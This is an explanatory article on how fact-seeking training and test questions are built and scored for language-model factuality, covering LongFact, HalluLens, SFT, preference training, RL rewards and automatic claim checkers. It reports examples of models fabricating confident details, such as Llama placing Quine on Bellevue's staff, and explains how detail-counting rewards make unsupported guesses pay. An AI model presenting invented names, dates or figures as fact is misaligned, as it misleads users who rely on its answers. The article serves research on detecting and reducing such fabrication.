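# Training questions that demand specific facts, and why they can lead language models to fabricate

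## What are fact-seeking training questions, and what can go wrong with them?

A fact-seeking question, unlike a request for a limerick, is a prompt that a language model can answer well only with true statements about the world. An example is "What is the purpose of a DNS resolver?" Developers use thousands of these questions to train language models (programs that compose text by predicting one fragment of a word after another) and to test their accuracy. They usually have other models write the questions. Good answers are full of names, dates, numbers and places. When a model lacks one of these details, it often supplies one anyway. Researchers call the result a hallucination or a fabrication, meaning a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by evidence.

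*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 study from Meta by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, gives an example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta lets anyone download, was asked "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" Bellevue is a large public hospital in New York, and a few sentences would have answered the question. The model instead gave exact details of the hospital's founding, reported a riot with a death toll, and described the philosopher Quine as a psychiatrist on the staff. W. V. O. Quine was a logician at Harvard and never practised psychiatry, so anyone who has heard of him can see that this detail is false. The founding details and the death toll are harder to check. Bellevue does have a founding date (1736, as an almshouse) and New York has had riots, so a reader can't tell from the wording which such claims are invented and has to look them up. After the training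 that Chen and colleagues devised, the same model's answer contained no riot and named no member of staff.

### The question, the answer and the label

A fact-seeking question is separate from the answer that a model writes to it, and from the label or reward that somebody then gives that answer. Thousands of such questions therefore do not necessarily teach a model to invent things.

A question contains no facts beyond those its wording presupposes, and asking a model a question doesn't change the model. Its parameters change only when a training procedure computes an update, which requires either an answer to imitate or a score to act on. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) assembled about 22,000 prompts, called LongFact++, and they note that the collection "does not itself serve as training data". They put the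 prompts to several models and had another model with web search label the names, dates and citations in the answers as supported or not. They then used the labelled answers to train a detector of invented details. Another developer could use the same prompts with carefully checked answers to train a model to be accurate, but a careless developer could attach answers like the Quine one instead.

Developers commonly use one of three methods to train a model on answers or scores. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer pairs each question with a finished answer, and the model learns to reproduce it. Training raises the probability that the model would write each piece of the answer, whether or not the answer is true. If the answer places Quine at Bellevue, the model becomes more likely to say so.

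Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question. A person, another model or a fact-checking program marks one answer in each pair as better. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then raises the probability of that answer relative to the other.

Online reinforcement learning (RL) needs no prewritten answers, because the model writes its own during training. It writes several answers to each question (four in Chen and colleagues' runs), and a program scores each one immediately. The update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. In a variant called GRPO, an answer counts as high-scoring if it scores above the average of the model's answers to the same question. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so a false date in a high-scoring answer also becomes more likely.

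### Elicited and learned fabrication

The Quine sentence is an elicited fabrication, one that a model produced in response to a question, without further training. A learned fabrication is one that training has made more frequent. A single answer isn't enough to tell the two apart, because they differ in how the model behaved before and after training.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) made that comparison in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They took six open models that write out their reasoning before answering and trained them with RL on two sets of 3,609 questions, one of general trivia and one about a collection of articles and stories. Only the final answer determined the reward. In their example, a model wrongly places Mount Everest in Arizona in its reasoning but correctly names the mountain in its answer, so the whole text is rewarded, including the error.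 They extracted false statements from such rewarded texts, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and checked at eight points during training how often the model picked its own earlier falsehood. For comparison, they did the same with falsehoods the models had produced on questions kept out of training.

Questions had elicited both falsehoods that were rewarded and falsehoods that received no training signal. Recall of the rewarded ones rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, while recall of the others rose by only 0.17. When "none of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after a falsehood had been rewarded than before, so the training also made them somewhat less willing to abstain. Whether the model had retracted the false statement a line later made practically no difference.

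This is the most direct evidence for the distinction, but its reach is limited. Picking a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn against reading their scores as rates of fabrication in free writing. They also tracked the probability that the models assigned to the false statements as text, and it rose in the same pattern. The falsehoods were in the reasoning, and the questions had short answers, so we can't tell from the experiment how large the effect would be for long, detailed answers.

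If elicited fabrications do so little harm by themselves, a developer may well want many of them. Preference training needs a worse answer to compare with the better one, RL needs low-scoring answers to make less likely, and a detector needs examples of what it should detect. Obeso and colleagues wanted their prompts to produce answers with many hallucinations. They chose well-known court cases for their legal questions because models mostly refused to answer questions about obscure ones, and a refusal contains almost nothing for a detector to learn from.

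Other developers plant the errors themselves, so they know where each one is. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) includes an instruction for a model to rewrite a correct answer with two or three factual errors while keeping it fluent, confident and plausible. The test material in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) consists of altered Wikipedia passages and of encyclopaedia-style entries on things that do not exist. An error elicited from a particular model is better evidence of where that model goes wrong, but somebody has to find it. If the checker misses the error and gives the answer a good mark, training reinforces the error.

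### Measuring an answer

Short answers are easy to check. A trivia question has one right answer, and the model gives it, gives a different one, or abstains. A long answer can contain a correct date and an invented name in the same sentence, so a single grade for the whole answer provides little information. Researchers therefore split long answers into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and use automatic systems to look for evidence on each claim.

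Two numbers come out of this. If T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that evidence supports, then

factual precision = F / T

detail level = F

Take an invented lighthouse and an invented answer: "The Orrin lighthouse stands on the island of Skerra. The engineer Thomas Vail built it in 1871. The tower is 34 metres tall, and two keepers died there in the storm of 1902." One way of splitting this gives five claims: the island, the engineer, the year of construction, the height, and the deaths in the storm. Suppose that a checker finds evidence for the island, the year and the height, and none for the engineer or the deaths. Then F = 3 and T = 5, so precision is 60% and the detail level is 3. (A finer split would separate the deaths from the date of the storm. If neither had support, precision would drop to 50% without a word of the answer changing.)

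The two measures do not necessarily rise or fall together. For example, a more cautious version of this answer would give only the island and the century, while a longer version would add ten more claims, half of them supported.

| Answer | Supported claims (F) | All claims (T) | Factual precision | Detail level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Original | 3 | 5 | 60% | 3 |
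| Longer | 8 | 15 | 53% | 8 |

The longer answer contains the most true claims but also seven unsupported ones, while the cautious answer has no unsupported claims. The best answer depends on what the reader needs and whether anyone will check it. Real answers can look much like the longer one. Chen and colleagues measured an average precision of 45.0% for the original Llama model across six sets of test questions, with 23.5 supported claims per answer.

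### Where the demand for detail enters

A developer can ask for detail at three points, and they differ in whether they act on the answer or on the model.

A question's topic can make it demand specific facts. Obeso and colleagues found that the questions in an earlier collection, LongFact, often produced vague and generic answers. They therefore had a model propose narrow subjects, such as the molecular mechanisms by which herpesviruses copy their DNA, instead of broad fields such as medicine. A model can write a page on medicine from common knowledge, but a page on herpesvirus replication requires particular proteins and findings. A model that knows these only vaguely must either stay general or guess.

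A developer can also add a request for details to every question. The one that Obeso and colleagues took from LongFact begins "Provide as many specific details and examples as possible" and then lists names of people, numbers, events, locations, dates and times. It does not tell the model to leave out details it is unsure of. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* reports relatively high hallucination rates for named things and especially for numbers and dates, which are among the details the request covers.

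A narrow topic and an instruction to give details both shape a model's answer. If they lead the model to fabricate, the prompt has only elicited the fabrication, but fabrication can become learned if the developer then trains a model to imitate that answer. Chen and colleagues put a nearly identical instruction in the prompt that produced sample answers for the first stage of their training, but they also included worked examples in which the reasoning leaves out a detail whenever memory of it is uncertain.

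The third point of entry is the reward, where the demand acts on the model directly. Suppose a model could add one more claim to its answer, with probability p of being supported. A reward equal to the detail level would rise by p on average, so any guess with some chance of being supported raises the expected reward, and a wrong guess doesn't lower it. With a reward equal to precision, the guess raises the expected reward only if (F + p)/(T + 1) is greater than F/T, which simplifies to p > F/T. For the lighthouse answer, the claim must be more than 60% likely to be supported. A claim at 30% would raise the expected detail level from 3 to 3.3 but lower the expected precision from 60% to 55%.

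*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a much harsher rule, which gives one point if the whole answer is correct and nothing otherwise. Adding the same claim, with its 30% chance of being correct, to an answer that is otherwise certain to be correct would cut the expected reward from 1 to 0.3. The rule therefore discourages doubtful details, but by itself it offers no extra reward for including true ones.

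Labels can penalize a lack of detail even when they don't count facts. The judge prompt in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* divides answers into two classes and groups vague or incomplete answers with those that contain invented names. A model that wrote only, and correctly, that Bellevue dates from the eighteenth century could therefore get the same label as one that falsely placed Quine on Bellevue's staff.

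## How are the questions generated?

Much of the work in this field builds on LongFact, a collection of 2,280 fact-seeking questions that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write questions about concepts and objects in each of 38 topics. An object can be a person, a place, an event, a law or a company. Each topic has 30 questions about concepts and 30 about objects.

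Huang and Chen (2024) used the same procedure to make training questions for *FactAlign*. They instructed the question-writing model that the object must be "very specific and niche" within its topic, but that the question must be general and not ask about a particular aspect, such as the object's history, significance or purpose. "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" has this form. The subject is narrow, but the answering model can choose which facts to include, so it can give details about founders, riots and staff or stay with generalities.

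These questions are easy to produce because nobody has to supply an answer. Huang and Chen had GPT-4 Turbo write a new set of 1,140 questions, 30 on each of 38 topics, for each of three rounds of training. To test how much the choice of topics matters, they trained a small model on general data plus questions from 19 of the topics and compared it with one trained on general data alone. The added questions raised a score that combines accuracy with the number of claims by 7.0 points on those 19 topics and by 4.0 points on the other 19. Part of the benefit therefore depends on having covered the topic, which is a reason to want a broad collection. Huang and Chen acknowledge that their collection is narrow in that each question is about a single object, a restriction they accepted to keep automatic checking reliable.

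The detail instruction, a sentence asking for as many names, numbers, dates and examples as possible, also comes from LongFact, but it isn't part of any question. Researchers append it to a question when they give it to a model, so some papers call it a postamble. Obeso and colleagues append it to all their questions, and Huang and Chen add a similar request when they test their models. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked their unassisted models for detailed information with each prompt from LongFact and three other test sets.

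Because the instruction is separate from the question, two papers can report results on LongFact while giving their models different inputs. A three-sentence reply to the question about Bellevue would be reasonable without the instruction, but would disregard an explicit request with it. A reader who compares error rates from two papers has to check whether both used the instruction.

### Narrower subjects

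Obeso and colleagues designed LongFact++ to elicit more specific details than LongFact does. About 20,000 of the prompts in LongFact++ are questions on narrow subjects. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet listed 1,000 such subjects in law, medicine, the natural sciences, engineering, history, geography, and arts and culture. For each subject, a model wrote 20 questions that differed in length, structure and focus. Obeso and colleagues also wanted this variety because real users do not always ask "What is X?"

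Another 500 prompts are questions about the lives of notable people, made by putting names from an earlier test set by Min and colleagues (2023) into a fixed template. A further 500 are questions about the facts behind cases on Wikipedia's list of landmark court decisions in the United States. The remaining 1,000 or so are about research topics and include a demand for references throughout the answer. Few requests call for denser detail, since each reference combines authors, a title, a year and usually a journal, and a model can invent any of these.

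The narrow-subject questions make up about 91% of the collection, but the test questions have a different mix. Obeso and colleagues drew 1,000 of the test questions from LongFact++ in equal shares from medicine, law, citations and biographies. Citations and biographies are about 7% of the collection but half of these 1,000 questions, so an error rate measured on these 1,000 doesn't describe LongFact++ as a whole. Obeso and colleagues also ran an automatic tagger over one model's answers to LongFact++ test questions. The most common kinds of named detail were dates, people and organisations, so the prompts do seem to bring out the sort of detail that the instruction lists.

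### Questions modelled on real users

Questions from real users would be more realistic than any of these. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the Meta researchers first tried to extract some from WildChat, a large archive of conversations between people and chatbots. They used a model to pick out the fact-seeking questions, but it could not classify such varied messages reliably, and many low-quality prompts got through. This kind of selection has worked on a smaller scale. An earlier team chose 241 fact-seeking instructions from 805 real ones to make AlpacaFact, one of the test sets the Meta researchers used later.

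The Meta researchers then had Llama 4, their company's model, write new questions that imitated real ones. Each request included two LongFact questions, as examples of prompts that need facts, and four WildChat messages, as examples of what people type. Llama 4 had to write one new prompt that required factual knowledge but was closer to everyday life. The researchers collected 7,000 questions this way and set aside 3,000 for SFT and 4,000 for RL.

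Their template also states that most factual prompts involve named entities, such as historical figures and events, and that the new ones should "go beyond such prompts" to commonly known knowledge. The eight randomly chosen questions printed in the paper fit this request. They include questions about how credit card companies calculate interest, how OLED screens differ from QLED ones, why electricity passes more easily through some materials than others, and how barriers keep seawater out of coastal groundwater.

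None of the eight is about a particular person, place or event. A good answer about credit card interest, for example, explains a calculation and may not contain any names or dates. But eight is a small sample of 7,000. If half the collection were about particular people, places or events, a random draw of eight would miss all of those questions once in 256 times. If 30% were, it would miss them all about once in 17 times. The sample therefore rules out a collection dominated by such questions, but not one with a sizeable minority of them.

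Both collections borrow from LongFact, but Obeso and colleagues wanted more names and dates, while the Meta researchers steered Llama 4 away from them. Yet the tests for the Meta model include 183 requests for the biography of a named person, along with 250 LongFact questions about objects. Even before the Meta researchers' training, evidence supported 60.0% of the claims that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made on the LongFact questions, but only 25.9% of its claims in the biographies. A developer who measured fabrication only on questions about credit cards and display technology could therefore find much less of it than one who tested the same model on biographies.

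### Questions written from a passage

A model can write a question from its own knowledge, but the question comes without an answer, so someone must later look for evidence on each claim in the reply. If the model instead writes a question that a given passage answers, someone can check the reply against that passage, which avoids much of the search.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, made two sets of questions from texts. For one set, a model wrote one question for each of 2,000 long documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The questions were, for instance, about the consequences of an event, the reasoning behind a rule, or a comparison between two figures. The model in training sees the document when it answers, so it learns to stay faithful to a given text, which is a different skill from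 recalling facts correctly.

The second set does require recall. It starts from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with web search results for each. Wang and colleagues had their starting model attempt each question eight times and kept the questions it answered correctly in some attempts but not all. They dropped questions whose documents were too short to check an answer against or too long to process efficiently. Another model then read the documents and rewrote each trivia question as an open-ended one. In their prompt's example, "Who won the 2008 Men's Singles Final at Wimbledon?" becomes "Introduce Rafael Nadal and explain why he is known as 'The King of Clay'." Suggested topics in the prompt include a person's important experiences, influence and honours, and an event's causes, timeline and the people involved. Good answers will therefore contain many names and dates. The model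 in training has to produce them from memory, because only the model that checks its answer sees the documents.

Rewriting a question after it has been selected makes the selection a weaker guide to how well the model can answer it. A model that names Nadal in three of eight attempts doesn't reliably recall who won that final. The rewritten question includes Nadal's name and is about his career and nickname, which the same model may recall very well or hardly at all.

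Checking answers against a reference text can also mark true claims as unsupported. The checking prompt forbids outside knowledge and counts a sentence as supported only if the text clearly supports it. If the documents on Nadal don't mention his birthplace, a correct statement of it is marked unsupported. This problem is much smaller for questions with one short answer than for requests to introduce somebody.

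Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) build the test in *HalluLens* from Wikipedia passages. Unlike most researchers, they count a statement as hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or the text it was given, even if the statement is true. They assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, so the questions should cover material the models have already seen.

For their short questions, Bang and colleagues sort well-written Wikipedia pages into ten levels by how central each page is in the encyclopaedia's network of links. They treat this as a rough guide to how often the page's content appears in training data. They take 500 pages from each level and pick one section at random from each page. A model writes a question about the section, and in a separate step a model tries to answer it from that section alone. If it can't, they generate a new question. They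 discard questions whose answers exceed ten words. In a subset they checked, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct. If the subset is representative, about 140 of the 5,000 questions have a wrong reference answer.

Their long-form test, LongWiki, has 250 questions, such as "Describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion." Bang and colleagues apply the same answerability check, and also have a model write a trial answer from the passage. They drop the question if that answer has fewer than four sentences. They generate new questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train a model on them beforehand. Results on the short questions varied little between versions, with an average standard deviation below 1.01% over three runs.

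Passage-based questions are often unrealistic. One short question in HalluLens asks what rank the film *Honeyland* reached in a particular poll of more than 300 critics. Hardly anybody would ask this without the source page open. Wang and colleagues had to instruct their question writer not to use phrases such as "based on the references", since the answering model is not given any references.

*LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a method that needs no outside text. A model invents a small fictional world and writes questions, supporting facts and answers about it. The model then expands the facts into long documents, and a program discards any question whose answer no longer appears in them. Because the world is fictional, the method can train a model to find and combine facts in documents but not to recall facts about the real world.

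The following table compares the recipes for real-world facts. The entries on realism and detail are judgements based on the published prompts and examples.

| Question set | Resemblance to what users ask | Reference answer | Work per question | Demand for names and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Limited: general questions about one thing | None | One short request to a model | Moderate without the detail instruction |
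| LongFact++ | Better: varied wording, but specialised subjects | None | One of 20 questions per subject, or a template | High |
| Llama 4 questions | Closest: modelled on real messages | None | One request with six examples | Low in the published samples |
| FineWeb questions | Fair for work with documents | In a document the model sees | A model reads 8,000 to 20,000 tokens | Depends on the document |
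| TriviaQA rewrites | Fair: like prompts for an encyclopaedia entry | In documents the model does not see | Eight trial answers, then a rewrite | High |
| LongWiki | Fair to good | In Wikipedia | A question, an answerability check and a trial answer | Depends on the page |

Generating 2,000 questions from FineWeb documents means processing between 16 and 40 million tokens (word fragments), far more than a short request to Llama 4 requires. But the checker can then use those documents as evidence. Questions without a reference take less effort to generate, but checking them requires a search for every claim in every answer.

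### False premises

A question can itself contain a falsehood. Suppose a model writes "Why did Thomas Vail build the Orrin lighthouse on Skerra?" The question presupposes that the lighthouse exists, that it stands on Skerra, and that Vail built it. If any of this is false, a model that accepts it can hardly answer without inventing Vail's reasons. The question writers are language models too, and can fabricate as easily as the models they test. Requesting questions on a niche subject plausibly makes fabrication more likely, because the question writers have less information about it.

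Taking subjects from an existing list removes part of the risk that a question has a false premise. The court cases and people in LongFact++ are real because they come from a human-made list, and the template adds almost nothing that could be false. The source of the 20,000 questions on narrow subjects offers no such protection. The Llama 4 template also has no step for checking a new question's premises, although commonly known subjects should lead to fewer false ones.

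Recipes that start from a passage offer the best protection. Wang and colleagues instruct the question writer to ask only what the documents can fully answer and verify. Bang and colleagues add a check in which a model has to answer the question from the passage, which can catch cases where the question writer didn't follow its instructions. Both methods depend on a model reading the passage correctly, and neither would detect a mistake in the passage itself.

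A false premise in a question can distort the evaluation as well as the answer. Because HalluLens treats all its questions as valid, its judge does not count a correction of the question as a refusal. The judge grades the correction as an attempted answer and counts anything incorrect or unverifiable as a hallucination. If a question did have a false premise, a model that pointed this out could therefore receive the same mark as one that answered as if the premise were true.

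Some developers include impossible questions on purpose. Bang and colleagues combine parts of real names to name animals, plants and medicines that do not exist, and they have language models invent businesses, events and products. A model might then be asked about the animal "Penapis lusitanica" or a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Any description it gives is a fabrication, so checking the answer requires no search for evidence. Wang and colleagues made a quarter of the math problems in their training data unanswerable. In both cases the developer knows which questions have no answer and can credit a model for saying so.

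Wan and Chen's results suggest that another way to find broken questions is to check the ones the model never answers correctly. They had the model answer each of its own questions several times and kept only those with mixed results, since a model learns nothing from RL on a question if all its answers get the same score. The smaller of their two models was always right on 69.3% of the questions and never right on 13.0%, which left 17.7%. Many of the questions that the model never answered correctly were defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing.

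This filter would cause a serious problem with questions about the real world. A model may fail a question every time because the question is faulty or because the model doesn't know the fact. A developer who discards all consistent failures therefore loses sound questions along with faulty ones, and those sound questions are the kind on which a model is likely to fabricate.

### What the selection leaves out

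Several of the methods remove questions or answers because a model declined to answer. Obeso and colleagues avoided obscure court cases and filtered out explicit refusals to their biography questions. Bang and colleagues built LongWiki only from the five more central levels of Wikipedia pages, because a test on which models mostly abstain shows little about what they invent in long answers. Leaving out refusals also makes sense for training a detector.

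While the LongFact++ filters make refusals look rarer than they are, the filter used for FactBench, one of the test sets in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, makes errors look more common. FactBench consists of real user prompts, but its creators used the hallucination scores of various models' answers to pick the challenging ones, so a high error rate on it is partly a result of that selection.

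Leaving out refusals can greatly change the share of wrong answers, including unverifiable ones. Bang and colleagues report refusals separately for their short questions, so readers can calculate this share with and without refusals.

| Model | Refused | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 48.4% |
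| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 45.2% |

When refusals are excluded, the small Llama model and GPT-4o look about equally prone to error. Over all questions, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer more than five times as often, though it also gave six times as many correct ones. The last column is useful for judging how far to trust an answer, and the one before it for estimating how many false statements a model will spread.

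Refusals also change which questions remain. All three models received questions from the same ten levels of difficulty, but the small Llama model attempted only about one in six of them. Bang and colleagues found that the Llama models refused more often on the most obscure pages, so the questions those models attempted were probably easier than average. GPT-4o attempted nearly all of its questions, so the similar error rates in the last column come from questions of different difficulty. When a developer collects answers from several models and deletes the refusals, the remaining answers can likewise cover different questions for each model, even if every model received the same prompts. If the developer uses those answers for SFT, the training data has no examples of a model declining to answer.

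## How is fabrication counted in an answer full of details?

Before a program can look for evidence on an atomic claim, it has to make sure that the claim makes sense on its own.

Suppose that a model writes this sentence about the invented Orrin lighthouse: "Thomas Vail, an engineer from Leith, built it in 1871 to a height of 34 metres." A program could split it into five claims:

1. Thomas Vail was an engineer.
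2. Thomas Vail came from Leith.
3. Thomas Vail built it.
4. It dates from 1871.
5. It is 34 metres tall.

Nobody could check the last three claims as written, because they don't identify "it". The program therefore replaces the pronoun with "the Orrin lighthouse on Skerra", a name it takes from the rest of the answer. It then turns each claim into a search query and collects the results. Suppose a register of lighthouses confirms the year and the height but lists Robert Munro as the builder, and no page mentions an engineer called Vail. A judge, usually another language model, compares each claim with its evidence. It marks the year and the height as supported and the other three claims as unsupported, so the precision is 2/5, or 40%.

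Elaborating on an invention lowers precision further. Here the model invented one person, but he accounts for three unsupported claims. If the model had left out his profession and home town, the sentence would contain three claims, two of them supported, and its precision would be 67%.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave their human annotators a third label, "irrelevant", which covers claims that depend on an earlier unsupported claim. Their published figures are consistent only with keeping these claims in the total, so the claims still lower a model's precision. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they reported a precision of 42.5%, which would have been 49.5% without the irrelevant claims. For PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, leaving them out raises precision from 71.5% to 85.4%.

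### Four automatic checkers

Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Few long answers would count as entirely correct. If an answer has 40 claims and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 40 are true is 13%.

For their human evaluation, Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Software split each biography into facts, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers checked the facts against English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. Their metric, FActScore, is the share of an answer's facts that the chosen source supports, averaged over the answers in which the model did not abstain. It therefore measures agreement with the source, here Wikipedia, rather than truth, and it counts a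 wrong birth year as much as a wrong cause of death.

Min and colleagues also built a program to replace the freelancers, and its average scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. A program could misjudge many individual claims and still produce an accurate average, because wrongly approved claims can offset wrongly rejected ones. A program that guessed at random would give InstructGPT a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points from the human result.

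Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the judgements on individual claims and describe two weaknesses of the FActScore program. It compares each claim with a single Wikipedia page, so it rejects facts that appear only on another page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, it marked the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported, because the evidence is on the film's page, not Flaherty's. It also doesn't rewrite claims to stand alone, so it may have to check who directed "the film" when the claim doesn't name the film.

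SAFE, which was introduced with LongFact, addresses both problems. It rewrites each claim, checks whether the claim is relevant to the question, and runs five Google searches by default before judging it. These steps take almost half an hour per answer if they run one after another.

Zhao and colleagues built BAFE to study how accuracy changes with answer length. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, and it rewrites the claim and runs one Google search only if the page doesn't support it. They left out SAFE's relevance check because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers, and they cite earlier evidence that the check removes relevant ones.

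The three programs were compared on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access labelled every claim, and the majority label was used.

| Checker | What it checks | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | All atomic claims | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Atomic claims it considers relevant | Five Google searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
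| BAFE | All atomic claims | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only | Google search | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |

BAFE did better than SAFE with far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page gives the judge more context than the short extracts in search results, and that SAFE's repeated searches return many duplicates and some distracting material. The advantage may be smaller on subjects that Wikipedia covers less well than it covers the people in this test. FActScore's figure is also low partly because its program checks only Wikipedia, while the human judges could use any source.

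An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless you know what share of the claims are true. When GPT-4o wrote biographies of about 500 words, BAFE found support for 90.5% of the claims. A program that approved every claim would have agreed with BAFE on 90.5% of them and caught no fabrications. The ranking of the three checkers is more informative than the percentages, since all three checked the same claims.

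The 786 claims were already split, so the comparison doesn't test the splitting. FastFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) uses as a test set, has 400 long answers, averaging 465 words, with human labels for both extracting claims and verifying them.

VeriScore, which Song and colleagues introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024), differs from the other three mainly in how it extracts claims. Its instructions exclude opinions, advice, hypothetical statements and personal experiences, because a search can't provide evidence for them. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with all the modifiers needed to identify the things involved. This way of extracting claims makes VeriScore usable on questions beyond biographies. A faster version was later used as a reward in training.

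VeriScore's claims can also be longer. It might extract only two from the lighthouse sentence: that Thomas Vail, an engineer from Leith, built the Orrin lighthouse in 1871, and that the lighthouse is 34 metres tall. Precision would then be 50% instead of 40%, and the correct year would get no credit because it is part of a false claim. But splitting too finely can also lose information. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that earlier methods often extract incomplete facts from long answers, especially when a fact spans several sentences.

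Researchers judge all these programs against human labels, which contain errors too. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Three of the labels were wrong, typically because the supporting information was not on the person's own page. Annotators had marked another seven claims as unsupported because the relevant Wikipedia pages didn't mention something they should have mentioned if it were true. According to UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense* notice for Yixiao Song, who led the work on VeriScore, domain experts reliably found factual errors in long answers that crowd workers and automatic measures often missed.

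### Precision, recall and an unknown total

The cautious answer about the lighthouse made only two claims and had a precision of 100%. If developers compare models by precision alone, a model can improve its score by leaving details out. Min and colleagues acknowledged this about FActScore, which also ignores questions that a model declines to answer.

The usual counterpart to precision is recall, the share of all relevant facts that an answer includes. A trivia question has one relevant fact, but nobody knows how many there are for "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" A complete list might include every director, building and epidemic in the hospital's history, and people would disagree about which facts are relevant.

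VeriScore replaces the unknown total with a constant, K, the number of claims that a good answer is expected to contain. With F supported claims, and with recall limited to 100%, the calculation is:

recall = F / K

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The choice of K can change which answer scores highest, as it does for the three earlier answers about the lighthouse.

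| Answer | Supported claims (F) | Precision | F1 if K = 3 | F1 if K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Original | 3 | 60% | 75% | 46% |
| Longer | 8 | 53% | 70% | 70% |

When K is 3, the cautious answer ranks first and the longer one last, but raising K to 8 reverses the ranking of the same answers.

Researchers describe K differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) defines it as the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a subject area. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes it as the median number of extracted claims, supported or not. The original Llama model in that study averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per answer. If those averages were typical of all the models in a comparison, its recall would be about 100% under the first definition and 52% under the second. Under either definition, K also depends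 on which models are compared, so adding a few models that make many claims can lower the recall of all the others.

A fixed K avoids this dependence but fits some questions badly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets K to 64 for both LongFact and FACTORY, a collection of much more specific questions. The original Llama model averaged 36.8 supported claims per answer on LongFact and 7.8 on the hard part of FACTORY, which would give it a recall of 57.5% and 12.2%. The lower recall on FACTORY may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, but a narrow question may also have fewer than 64 relevant facts.

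*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, reports F, the number of supported claims, without converting it to recall. It objects that K does not reflect how many claims an answer could contain, and that recall can exceed 100% unless it is capped. Reporting F avoids having to choose K. But F can't show whether 20 supported claims are many or few for a particular question, and it rises when a model adds true statements that have little to do with the question. It is most useful alongside precision, for comparing models on the same questions.

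*VeriFact* takes another approach with FactRBench, a set of questions with lists of reference facts. For questions from Reddit, the lists contain verified facts from several highly rated human answers. This gives recall an explicit total, but the total includes only what a few people chose to write, so a model gets no recall credit for a true and relevant fact that none of them mentioned.

### Labelling each name and date

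Obeso and colleagues needed labels for a detector that reads an answer word by word. Atomic claims don't provide these, because once a program has rewritten a sentence as separate claims, it is no longer clear which of the original words were wrong. The researchers therefore labelled the entities (names, places, dates, quantities and citations) in the original answer. In the lighthouse sentence, the entities are Thomas Vail, Leith, 1871 and 34 metres. Two of the four are wrong, so the hallucination rate is 50%, compared with 60% for atomic claims.

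Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, labelled the entities. It was told to extract the shortest stretch of text containing each entity, search for evidence, and choose "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be correct in its context as well as real, so Quine's name in an answer about Bellevue's psychiatrists should fail. A program then discarded every entity that did not match the answer's text exactly, because the labelling model sometimes made up passages.

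Some errors involve a combination of details rather than a single name or number. For example, an answer may say that a person was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 when they were not. In such cases the labelling model often marked the whole phrase. Such phrases are a minority, as half of the extracted entities were no longer than five tokens (words or parts of words).

Obeso and colleagues audited the labels in two main ways. In one, a person who could not see the labels checked 50 randomly chosen entities on the web and agreed with the model on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

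For a larger test, they had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and then plant errors in them, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The labelling model caught 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) and missed the rest only because it never extracted them. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unchanged text.

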